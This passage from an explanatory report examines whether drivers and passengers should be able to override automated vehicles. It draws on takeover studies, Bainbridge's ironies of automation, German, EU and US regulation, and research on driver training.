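The best recent evidence comes from real roads. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. After excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off.

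Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

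This doesn't prove that people make things worse, because the gap was already closing, a driver's braking takes a moment to build up, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it alone. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, and applied it to the moments before they took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the modelled human driver would have allowed. They may have been correcting a real error or may just have preferred a larger gap.

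These drivers had a duty to watch the road. A fallback user in a Level 3 car may look up from a film, see brake lights and grab the wheel, knowing far less than they did about what is around her. None of these studies counts how many crashes such unrequested interventions prevent and how many they cause, which we would need to know to judge the override on safety.

### A sum with invented numbers

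In a simple model, let E be the number of system errors per million kilometres that would end in a crash if nobody intervened, p the share of those errors that humans correct, and C the number of crashes per million kilometres that humans cause by intervening when they should have left the system alone. The override prevents p × E crashes and adds C, so it lowers the total only if p × E is larger than C.

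All the numbers below are invented.

| Case, per million km | E | p | C | Crashes without an override | Crashes with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| System ten times better | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ten times better, and C falls in step | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ten times better, and the car blocks some inputs | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

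With the early system, drivers correct one error and cause 0.6 crashes, for a net saving of 0.4. When the system becomes ten times better, they correct only 0.1 errors but still cause 0.6 crashes, for a net loss of 0.5, even though the drivers are no worse than before. With these values of p and C, the override stops helping once the system makes fewer than 1.2 errors per million kilometres.

The result for the better system depends heavily on the assumption that C stays the same. If drivers mostly intervene in response to real errors, a system with fewer errors should prompt fewer interventions, and C may fall along with E. In the third case, C falls by the same factor as E, and the override still helps a little. But if drivers mostly intervene because they dislike how the car drives, a safer system may prompt nearly as many interventions as before. The recordings of voluntary adjustments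 suggest this, although most adjustments are probably harmless. The share p could also fall, since a driver who has seen no error for a year has little reason to expect one.

Regulation 157 allows the car to block dangerous inputs in some circumstances. In the last case, the car blocks four-fifths of the harmful interventions and a tenth of the useful ones, which leaves the override with almost no net effect on safety. These rates may be too optimistic, because the car would assess the driver's inputs with the same sensors whose errors she may need to correct.

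The model also counts a scraped bumper and a fatal crash equally. An override could increase the number of crashes and still save lives if drivers mostly caused minor collisions and prevented serious ones. It could also reduce the number of crashes but increase deaths if drivers mostly prevented minor collisions and caused serious ones.

### The human as backup

People and machines make different mistakes, so a person may catch an error that the system cannot detect. In May 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode, a form of Level 2 assistance, hit a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Banks and colleagues recount that the car's emergency braking system neither warned him nor braked. Some speculated that its sensors had missed the trailer against a bright sky, or that the software had mistaken it for an overhead sign. A person watching the road might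 well have recognised the trailer.

But the driver did nothing to avoid it. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. He could have overridden the system, but apparently he was not paying enough attention to do so.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained the general problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In these settings, a designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, plus the job of watching the machine. Bainbridge argued that this makes the operator's contribution both more important and harder.

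Attention is part of the problem. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Drivers may also intervene without knowing enough about the current situation. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once must act on very little information. A driver who looks up from a book has only seconds to understand the situation, although traffic is easier to take in at a glance than a chemical process.

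Operators also lose manual skills they don't practise, and they need those skills most when something has gone wrong. Finally, a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check them. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A driver may then correct a manoeuvre that looked odd but was right, such as the car making room for a motorcycle she hadn't seen.

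Bainbridge mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. People sometimes override machines even when they have detected no fault. They may be bored or want to keep a skill they are proud of, and some drivers surely have similar motives.

Still, permitting a human backup is different from depending on one. Bainbridge's argument is a strong objection to a car that is safe only if its driver never stops watching. It is a much weaker objection to letting the driver act on something she happens to notice, such as a police officer waving traffic off the road or a smell of burning in the cabin. A car that needs no monitoring can still benefit from an occasional correction, provided that useless corrections don't outnumber useful ones by too much.

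Whether a driver's intervention helps depends on how much time she has. Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, and that engineers who can't provide one should not build the process if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. A manual shutdown can work when operators have several minutes to diagnose the problem. If the car is heading for a flooded road half a kilometre away, the driver has time to understand the problem and steer elsewhere. If it fails to brake for a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead at 130 km/h, she has less than two seconds, which is shorter than the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

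Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can simply stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is easy and cheap. Much of the safety value of an override might therefore come from letting the driver request a controlled stop without giving her the steering. That wouldn't help her swerve around an obstacle, but an unprepared driver is most likely to do harm when she swerves suddenly.

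### Can a driver have a duty to intervene?

If the law holds a driver responsible for what the car does, it seems only fair to let her control it. This idea underlies the ethics commission's first principle, and it does not depend on whether her interventions reduce crashes. But having an override does not by itself make it fair to hold her responsible.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the user of an automated car could have a duty to watch the road and intervene. Both were philosophers at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, and Nida-Rümelin later addressed the commission as an outside expert. They first consider a case in which automated cars reduce accidents by 15 per cent and a duty to intervene lowers deaths by another 15 per cent. Drivers would then seem morally obliged to look out for failures, as long as nobody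 blamed them for dangers they could not reasonably have foreseen in time.

They then ask whether people could fulfil such a duty in a car that drives at least as safely as the average human. They doubt it, partly because accidents are hard to predict when there is no tired or angry driver to warn of them. They also cite German figures from 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres. If an automated car had one every two million kilometres, a person driving 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch for more than 130 years, on average, to encounter one. They add that people might override a system that was doing nothing wrong, so interventions could eventually cause more accidents than they prevented. This is the change of sign in the model above, though they offered it as an educated guess and said that only data could settle it.

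Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a state defames a driver if it officially declares that her inattention killed someone when she never had a real chance to prevent the crash. They conclude that a duty to intervene may be acceptable while the technology develops, but becomes indefensible once people can no longer intervene effectively. Such a duty would also prevent blind people, and many elderly and disabled people, from using a car on their own.

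On this view, an override can leave a driver worse off. If she can't use it in practice, a manufacturer or a court may still say that she could have prevented the crash, and she may be blamed even though she had no effective control. Banks and colleagues make a related complaint about the Tesla crash, for which the American safety regulator named human error as the primary cause. They argue that investigators who stop there overlook how the system's design, name and marketing affected what the driver did.

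A defender of the duty could argue that the driver's responsibility begins before the emergency. She may not be able to react in one second, but she can decide not to set off exhausted, and she can stop if she notices that she is no longer alert. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider this possibility, along with technology that monitors alertness, and question whether it would work but don't rule it out. The argument is stronger for a fallback user than for someone who has to watch continuously. It's reasonable to blame a person who climbed into the back seat and missed a takeover request, but much less reasonable to blame one who responded within the normal range, though more slowly than most.

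Lawmakers could also compensate victims without pretending that the user could have steered away from the crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it fair for all users of automated cars to share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every use of a car puts other people at some risk. They reject holding the individual user personally to blame whenever her car crashes, because she did nothing different from other users and was merely unlucky.

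A driver's responsibility is a good reason for her to have an override only while she can be responsible. Keeping her liable while removing the override would be the worst combination. If the law releases her from responsibility for the driving, as British law does while an authorised feature is in control, this argument for the override largely disappears. She would still be responsible if she intervened and caused a crash. Holding her responsible for that is easier to justify than blaming her for failing to intervene, because she chose to act.

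### The freedom to be wrong

The argument from liberty for keeping the override does not depend on whether it saves lives. In the interview TUM published, Christoph Lütge said engineers had told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He gave no figures, and under the model above the engineers' claim would hold for some systems and not for others. But he was evidently willing to accept the claim and still defend a right to switch the automation off.

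The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) asked, under the heading "Overruling by humans", whether a driver might be obliged not to drive if that made the roads safer, or whether the human should keep ultimate responsibility until engineers could rule out accidents with complete certainty. It adopted neither position. It argued that autonomy includes being able to make objectively unreasonable decisions, and that even a well-meaning state can undermine a liberal society by designing such decisions out of large areas of life. "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", the members wrote. They did not claim that freedom always comes first either, and left the balance to democratic decisions that respect fundamental rights.

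Their examples are not very convincing. They mention an aggressive driving style and driving faster than the advisory speed limit, and elsewhere compare a tired person who wants to drive with a patient who refuses medicine. But the patient mostly endangers herself, while the tired driver may kill a cyclist who had no say. The Commission's own rules call for a balance between personal freedom and the freedom and safety of others. If an override adds 0.5 crashes per million kilometres, as in the invented example, some of the victims will be outside the car.

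A supporter of the override can reply that societies have never demanded the lowest possible risk from drivers, only an acceptable one. In the same example, the better system with an override has 0.7 crashes per million kilometres, less than half the early system's 1.6. If people were willing to share the road with the early system, it's not obvious why they may now forbid the owner of a much safer car to override it. The reply has some force, but people tend to accept less risk once a safer option is available, and the cyclist could fairly ask why the comparison should be with the older car.

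The more important question may be how much control liberty requires. Someone who wants to decide for herself whether to drive must be able to take over from the car, but the switch can take longer than half a second. The Commission accepted this for emergencies that leave no time for a handover, in which it wanted the vehicle to keep control. A driver who feels like driving the rest of the way home loses little if the car first makes her look at the road for a few seconds. The delay matters far more if she has spotted a lorry that the cameras have missed, but then her objection is about safety, and its strength depends on how often drivers in that position are right.

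## What control should passengers have in a vehicle with no driver?

A passenger in a driverless taxi is not accountable for the driving, so she has a much weaker claim to an override than a driver does. But she still needs a way to end the trip and get out if she feels ill, smells burning or realises that the car is taking her to the wrong place.

Passengers can request a stop, usually with a button on a screen or in the operator's app, but the system chooses where to pull over. A call button connects them to a remote assistant, who may be able to see the cabin and the road through the vehicle's cameras. A door release lets them out once the vehicle is stationary. An authorised person, such as a member of the operator's staff, can deactivate the system.

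In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, a person answers a question or approves a route while the system steers and brakes. The difference matters because signals take time to travel. At 50 km/h a car covers seven metres in half a second, so a person steering over a slow connection would always be reacting to an out-of-date image.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since 28 July 2021, covers vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area, which corresponds to Level 4. It still requires a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the vehicle or enable manoeuvres from outside (Library of Congress, 2021). The vehicle's registered keeper must insure the supervisor against liability.

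The Act's main provisions are now sections 1d to 1g of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909). Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a driverless shuttle, and the only way past it crosses a solid white line. The shuttle may not break a traffic rule on its own, so it stops in a minimal risk condition. It then sends the supervisor a proposed way round and data about the scene. If the data are sufficient to judge the manoeuvre and it would not endanger traffic, the supervisor approves it and the shuttle carries it out.

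In some situations the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre instead. The shuttle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, stop rather than carry it out. The supervisor can also stop the shuttle, as a driver could.

The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the role as no substitute for a driver, although the vehicle must be able to alert the supervisor when it needs a decision. One person could therefore supervise several vehicles. If the radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must stop by itself. This protects passengers from a hijacker, but someone who jams the signal could strand them.

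The occupants, like the supervisor, can deactivate the system "at any time". German law gives drivers a similarly worded right, but when a passenger deactivates the system, the vehicle brings itself to a stop. A Bundestag committee recommended the wording that requires it to stop in as safe a place as possible.

### What the EU requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the conditions for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Member states still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so Germany's supervisor role is compatible with the regulation.

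A manufacturer may include an on-board operator, a remote operator, or neither. Operators may not drive, but they can ask the vehicle to stop or change its route, and they can confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After an emergency stop, they can also ask it to move at up to 6 km/h to a nearby place where people can get out.

For passengers, the German and EU rules compare as follows.

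| What the passenger wants | German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1g | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| To stop | Occupants can deactivate the system at any time, and the vehicle then stops itself | Occupants must have a means of requesting a stop |
| To talk to somebody | The supervisor must contact occupants without delay once the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition | Occupants must be able to call the remote operator, if the design includes one |
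| To get out | No specific provision | In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out once the vehicle is stationary |
| To have someone see the problem | The vehicle sends the supervisor data about its situation | Cameras must show a remote operator the cabin and the surroundings |

Some fully automated vehicles have a driver's seat and can also be driven manually. The EU allows these "dual mode" vehicles to switch modes only at a standstill, so a passenger cannot use the steering wheel to take over while the vehicle is moving. In other vehicles, a person may drive only for maintenance or after an emergency stop, at no more than 6 km/h. She may do this from outside with a remote control if she stays within ten metres and can see the vehicle.

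The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change these passenger rules. It mainly added requirements for valet parking and made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers, while other driverless vehicles remain capped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. Valet parking systems may drive at up to 30 km/h and must undergo an override test, in which a person inside uses the controls. The system must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer", so the test does not guarantee that the person's input will override the system.

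### Smoke on a fast road

Suppose a passenger is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane when smoke rises from under her seat, and she presses the stop button. Under EU rules, manufacturers should aim for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared in such a stop, unless something has failed severely. If the car brakes at that rate, the choice of stopping place has the following consequences. The distances to the shoulder and the lay-by are invented.

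| Where the car stops | Distance from the request | Time | What she faces when she gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane, at once | 96 m | 7 seconds | Fast traffic on both sides |
| On the hard shoulder | 300 m | 14 seconds | Fast traffic on one side |
| In a lay-by | 1,000 m | 40 seconds | Little or no passing traffic |

Stopping in the lane gets the passenger out seven seconds sooner than stopping on the shoulder, but she then has to cross a lane of traffic on foot, perhaps with a child, and every driver behind must notice the stationary car in time. For most kinds of smoke, the seven seconds are not worth the added danger. The lay-by is harder to judge. Staying in the car another 26 seconds to reach it may be worthwhile if the smoke is faint, but could be fatal if there are flames at her feet.

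The system may be unable to tell these cases apart, since its sensors mostly face outwards. The passenger can feel the heat, and a remote assistant can look at the cabin and question her. The assistant might see that the smoke is blowing in from a burning field, in which case stopping would keep her in the smoke. But the stop request has to work without the assistant, because the connection may fail or smoke may obscure the cameras. The EU rules provide for this by requiring that passengers be able to request a stop whether or not the vehicle has a remote operator.

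The rules let a passenger ask for a stop but don't provide a way to say how urgent it is. The vehicle must look for the "safest possible place", and the performance requirements set no maximum time for reaching it. Two buttons, one for the next convenient place and one for an emergency, would give the system better information. A frightened passenger might press the wrong one, but the harm would be limited if the vehicle avoided stopping in a live lane whenever a shoulder was close, even in an emergency.

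Once the car has stopped, the passenger should decide whether to get out. The EU regulation makes automatic unlocking conditional on safety, but it doesn't apply that condition to a passenger letting herself out. If it did, a system that kept the doors shut because of passing traffic could trap her in a burning car.

### When the controls were not enough

In December 2024, Mike Johns, an American technology entrepreneur, was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his driverless Waymo began circling a car park. He filmed himself asking the company's support staff for help as it circled, and news outlets reported the incident the following month. Waymo did not charge him for the ride. It said the delay lasted about five minutes and that a software update had fixed the fault.

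Nobody was hurt, so an incident like this would not appear in a crash count. But it shows why a phone line to a human is a poor substitute for a stop control that works on its own. The person on the phone has to understand the problem before acting, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime.

Stopping can also be the problem. In San Francisco that autumn, two men stood in front of a Waymo, blocking the car, and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. She could open the door, but she was safer with it shut, and she had no driver who could reverse and leave. Waymo pointed to its support staff, who are available around the clock and can contact the police.

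Remote assistance can also fail for many vehicles at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the road. The company said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm. It said a surge of these requests had caused delays, and that it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the need for assistants during a power cut, but a different kind of emergency could cause another surge of requests.

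### The United States and the missing pedals

American federal rules mainly set what a vehicle must have before a company can sell it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, many of which assume a human driver. The braking standard requires a foot pedal, for example, and another standard requires a display of the selected gear. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to drop the display requirement for vehicles without manual controls.

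A company whose vehicle doesn't comply can apply for a temporary exemption. Amazon's Zoox applied in August 2025 for a robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers. To qualify, it had to show that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The R Street Institute, a think tank, supported the application.

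The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026) and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that it can charge for them once it has state and local approval. NHTSA will use authorisations to control where and how the vehicles operate, and it can widen these authorisations as the technology improves. Carrier Management (2026) reports that all of Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States and that the company must publish maps of where its vehicles run.

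Three weeks before the grant, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told CNBC that the agency would "absolutely" consider ending steering-wheel requirements for driverless cars. For a vehicle that no human will ever drive, he said, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable. The brake pedal may be a larger obstacle than the steering wheel. None of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption is specifically about steering, which suggests that federal rules mostly assume a steering wheel rather than require one.

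The EU also allows fully automated vehicles to have no manual controls, and it does not apply its rules on monitoring driver availability to them. Its new requirement for a camera that watches the driver concerns different vehicles from Morrison's remarks, though *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) presents the two as opposite answers to one question.

In June, NHTSA had already proposed removing the brake pedal, but only in vehicles that an automated system always drives. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on the same day the agency withdrew an earlier proposal for a national programme on the safety and transparency of automated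 vehicles.

Tesla, by contrast, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that investigators want to know how far the certification depends on Tesla's judgment that certain standards do not apply to such a car. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its reply discloses nothing, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

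At the start of December 2026, the old standards still applied. NHTSA had proposed changes to six of them, and Morrison said final rules would come soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tesla had extended the Cybercab service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

None of the changes on NHTSA's July list concerns a passenger's ability to request a stop or get out. The agency is updating its guidance on remote assistance and funding a three-year project towards the first performance standards for automated driving. But the guidance isn't binding, and the standards would test how well the system drives. For now, an American passenger's controls depend largely on the company, state rules, and any conditions attached to an exemption.

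### Would a steering wheel help?

Some people take taxis because they are drunk, tired, too young to drive or unable to see. If a driverless taxi had a working steering wheel, any of them could grab it, and so could a passenger who wanted to cause a crash. Even a sober, licensed passenger would be less prepared to take over than a fallback user, and the experiments on takeovers give little reason to think she would do it well at 100 km/h.

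The argument for keeping some controls is that passengers may need to move the vehicle after it has stopped. A taxi might fail on a level crossing or in the path of a flood or wildfire, and the flood or fire could also bring down the phone network that connects the taxi to its assistant. Passengers who are able to walk could get out and leave. With a steering wheel and a pedal, someone could move the vehicle out of danger or clear the way for a fire engine. NHTSA's finding about Zoox does not settle this, because it concerns the vehicle's overall safety, and a design that is safer on average can still leave someone stranded in a rare emergency.

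Most of this benefit doesn't require controls that work on the move. At the EU's limit of 6 km/h, a vehicle can clear a level crossing, but an unskilled or malicious person would find it hard to do much damage, especially as the system must normally keep detecting obstacles and help to stop the vehicle. The operator could restrict even this control to trained staff and emergency crews, though they may be far away when a passenger needs it. A manufacturer could let passengers use it too, after an assistant approves or once the connection has been down for some minutes.

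Slow manual control would still not help if the motor or brakes had failed, or if nobody aboard could drive. A blind passenger travelling alone cannot use a steering wheel, but she needs to find the stop button and door release by touch, and to hear where the car has stopped before she gets out.

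## What do users need to learn, and does training work?

A passenger in a driverless taxi needs to learn little more than where the stop button and door release are. Someone who shares the driving with an automated system must learn what it can and cannot do, who is responsible at each moment, how to take over and hand back control, and how to stay attentive or ready. The details depend on the level of automation.

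| What she must learn | With Level 2 driver assistance | With a Level 3 system |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can and cannot do | It may miss a stationary lorry, or follow the lane markings into roadworks | It drives only in certain conditions, such as dense motorway traffic |
| Who is responsible | She is driving the whole time | The system drives, but she must answer a takeover request |
| How to take over and hand back | Brake or steer whenever she needs to | Look around, take hold of the wheel, then drive; switch the system on only where it is safe |
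| How to stay attentive or ready | Keep watching the road with little else to do | Stay awake, in her seat and able to put her book down |

Training fairly reliably improves what people know about these systems. There is less evidence that it improves what they do at the wheel, and very little on whether any improvement lasts.

### Wrong about the system, or wrong about the mode

A driver's mental model is her understanding of how the system behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. Merriman, Revell and Plant tested the mental models of 45 drivers in a simulator for *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*. In one scene they used a torch to create glare, which the simulated system was not designed for. Of the 15 drivers who had received no training, 12 judged it safe to switch the automation on. Some reasoned that "if I can see, so can the automation", and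 others thought its sensors would see better than they could.

Mode confusion is a mistake about which system is on, and so about who is driving. Suppose the woman on the motorway owns a car with both driver assistance and a Level 3 system. In the jam, the Level 3 system drives while she reads. The traffic clears, she takes over, and a few minutes later she switches on driver assistance. The wheel moves by itself, as it did in the jam, so she picks up her book again. She knows that driver assistance can miss a stationary lorry, but she has lost track of which system is on. More training on what driver assistance can miss would not help her, though a clearer display might.

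### Manuals, videos and short guides

Early experiments often compared owner's manuals with more engaging kinds of training. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) found that a manual and an interactive tutorial both helped people form a mental model. Manuals seemed less effective when drivers had to act. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) lists a 2019 experiment in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. In *Is text-based user manual enough?*, Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) gave 30 people with little or no experience of automation a written guide, a video or an interactive guide with practice. The written-guide group scored lower than the other two on one test of knowledge, and the interactive guide improved takeovers in a simulator.

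Still, people who actually read a manual can learn a lot from it. Merriman and colleagues gave 15 of their drivers a nine-page manual. Another 15 took an online course of about 45 minutes, with 20 video clips, questions, feedback and a five-step procedure for turning on the automation. Each driver then had up to two minutes in each of five motorway scenes to decide whether to use the automation. The table shows how many drivers in each group decided wrongly.

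| Scene | Right decision | No training | Manual | Video course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rural motorway | Switch on | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Clear but busier motorway | Switch on | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Potholes | Drive manually | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris on the road | Drive manually | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | Drive manually | 12 | 1 | 2 |

In the three unsafe scenes, untrained drivers wrongly switched the automation on 29 times out of 45. The manual cut this to 14 and the course to 15, mostly by correcting the mistake about glare. Neither did much to reduce mistakes about potholes. None of the ten course-takers who got the pothole scene wrong mentioned the road surface, so they may not have noticed the potholes, in which case knowing the rule wouldn't have helped.

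The course-takers made no better decisions than the manual readers, although they found the task less mentally demanding and gave fuller reasons for what they did. But this manual had advantages that manuals normally lack, because it was short and a researcher reminded people who finished early how much of their 45 minutes remained.

Real manuals are less helpful. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, read manuals from 12 carmakers and found that even the names of the systems vary. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, is also called "Dynamic Radar Cruise Control" and "Smart Cruise Control". The researchers then divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used such systems into three groups. The first read extracts from manuals. The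 second read a short illustrated guide to what the systems do, where they fail and when to take over. The third practised in a simulator with eight situations in which the systems can fail, such as fog, a sharp bend and a motorcycle riding off-centre in its lane.

The illustrated guide had the best results. Its readers scored significantly higher on a quiz than the manual readers did, and in a real car they switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers count this as safer engagement, but more use is an improvement only if it happens in the right places. The study also split just 36 people into three groups, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

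### From knowing to doing

Zhang, Kim and Brennan ran two experiments on driver assistance, with 60 people in each. The first compared the content of the training. Everybody learned what the assistance does, how to switch it on and off, and where it fails. One group also answered questions and got feedback, and another had extra material on distraction and excessive trust. The second experiment compared training by video with training in a real car, and also compared watching a demonstration with practising. Afterwards everyone drove a simulator that included situations the assistance could not handle.

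Knowledge improved in every group, most of all with feedback, and more in the car than with the video. But no form of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the assistance off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, though not consistently. Since every participant had some training before the simulator drive, the experiments can't show whether untrained people would have done worse. They do suggest that a higher score on a knowledge test is a poor sign of better decisions on the road, where drivers have to notice for themselves the situations that a test question would describe to them.

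Some researchers have therefore tried to teach habits as well as facts. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, devised a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, take over". The driver checks herself, the hazards, all the mirrors and the blind spots, then assesses her position and her next step before taking the controls. The researchers tested the routine in a simulator with 24 people. Some took an interactive course that included it, and the rest read a manual modelled on one for a car already on sale. A simulated Level 3 car then drove for ten minutes while participants did other things, and gave them 60 seconds' notice to prepare to drive.

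| Average result | Manual | CHAT course |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving and the handover | 16.8 | 47 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road | 21.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Further time before dropping the other activity | 11.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 2.3 s | 4.3 s |

A car was tailgating the drivers during the handover. Ten of the 11 CHAT drivers with a recorded result noticed it, compared with three of the manual readers. This large difference matters because a driver who brakes without knowing about a tailgater may cause a crash. Yet the two groups controlled the car about equally well after taking over, perhaps because the course taught no physical takeover skills. Both groups also, on average, put their other activity aside well within the minute, so the time saved mattered less than it would after a short warning.

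Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, did teach physical skills. They recruited 48 new drivers in China, averaging 22 years old, and split them into three equal groups. The baseline group learned only how to use the system. The other two also studied past crashes, the limits of automation, the effects of distraction and their own legal responsibility. One of these two then practised taking over four times, with feedback after each attempt. In the test, participants did sums or a memory task while a Level 3 car drove, and then had six or ten seconds to take over before roadworks or thick fog.

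Both fuller courses cut reaction time by about 0.8 seconds compared with the baseline. That is nearly a third of the average takeover time in the meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues cite. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in 0.8 seconds. Adding practice to the lessons did not make drivers any faster, but those who had practised kept about 11 centimetres closer to the middle of the lane than the baseline group and found the takeovers less demanding. Lessons alone had neither effect.

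Some of the improvement, however, may have come from trained drivers who were already half watching the road before the takeover request. They looked at the screen with their sums or memory task less than the baseline group did, by about 15 percentage points with the lessons alone and 23 with practice. A Level 3 system is supposed to let people look away, and these drivers might stop watching the road after a few months in which nothing went wrong.

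### Does it last, and does it carry over?

Wang and colleagues tested people immediately after the training and acknowledge that the benefits may not last. Merriman and colleagues offered their drivers a five-minute break between the training and the simulator, and Shaw and colleagues saw each driver only once. A car owner may go six months before a takeover request that matters, and none of these experiments shows how much she would remember by then.

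Drivers are likely to forget some of what they learn. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2015 study of adaptive cruise control in which limitations that drivers never experienced tended to drop out of their mental models. Drivers most need to remember the rare failures, but they get fewer reminders of them as systems improve. Repeating the training may help. *Driving Education Advancements of Novice Drivers* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which training drivers twice improved hazard anticipation more than training them once. That training covered ordinary road hazards, so researchers would still have to test whether repetition helps with automation.

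It's also uncertain whether training helps in situations that the lessons didn't cover. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, included both events that their training had covered and events it had not. One of their courses had extra benefits for the covered events, such as drivers looking longer at signs of what was about to happen. Zhang, Kim and Brennan saw hints that in-car training helped most in situations resembling the lesson, while videos helped across a wider range, but they call these findings inconclusive.

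No course can cover everything that might go wrong. Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite road tests from 2022 in which five Level 2 systems made an error, such as leaving the lane or failing to slow down, about once every eight miles (13 kilometres). Most errors involved lane keeping. A driver who sees errors that often will at least learn that the system is fallible, but if it erred once every 8,000 miles, she would have to learn this from someone else.

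### Confidence and familiarity

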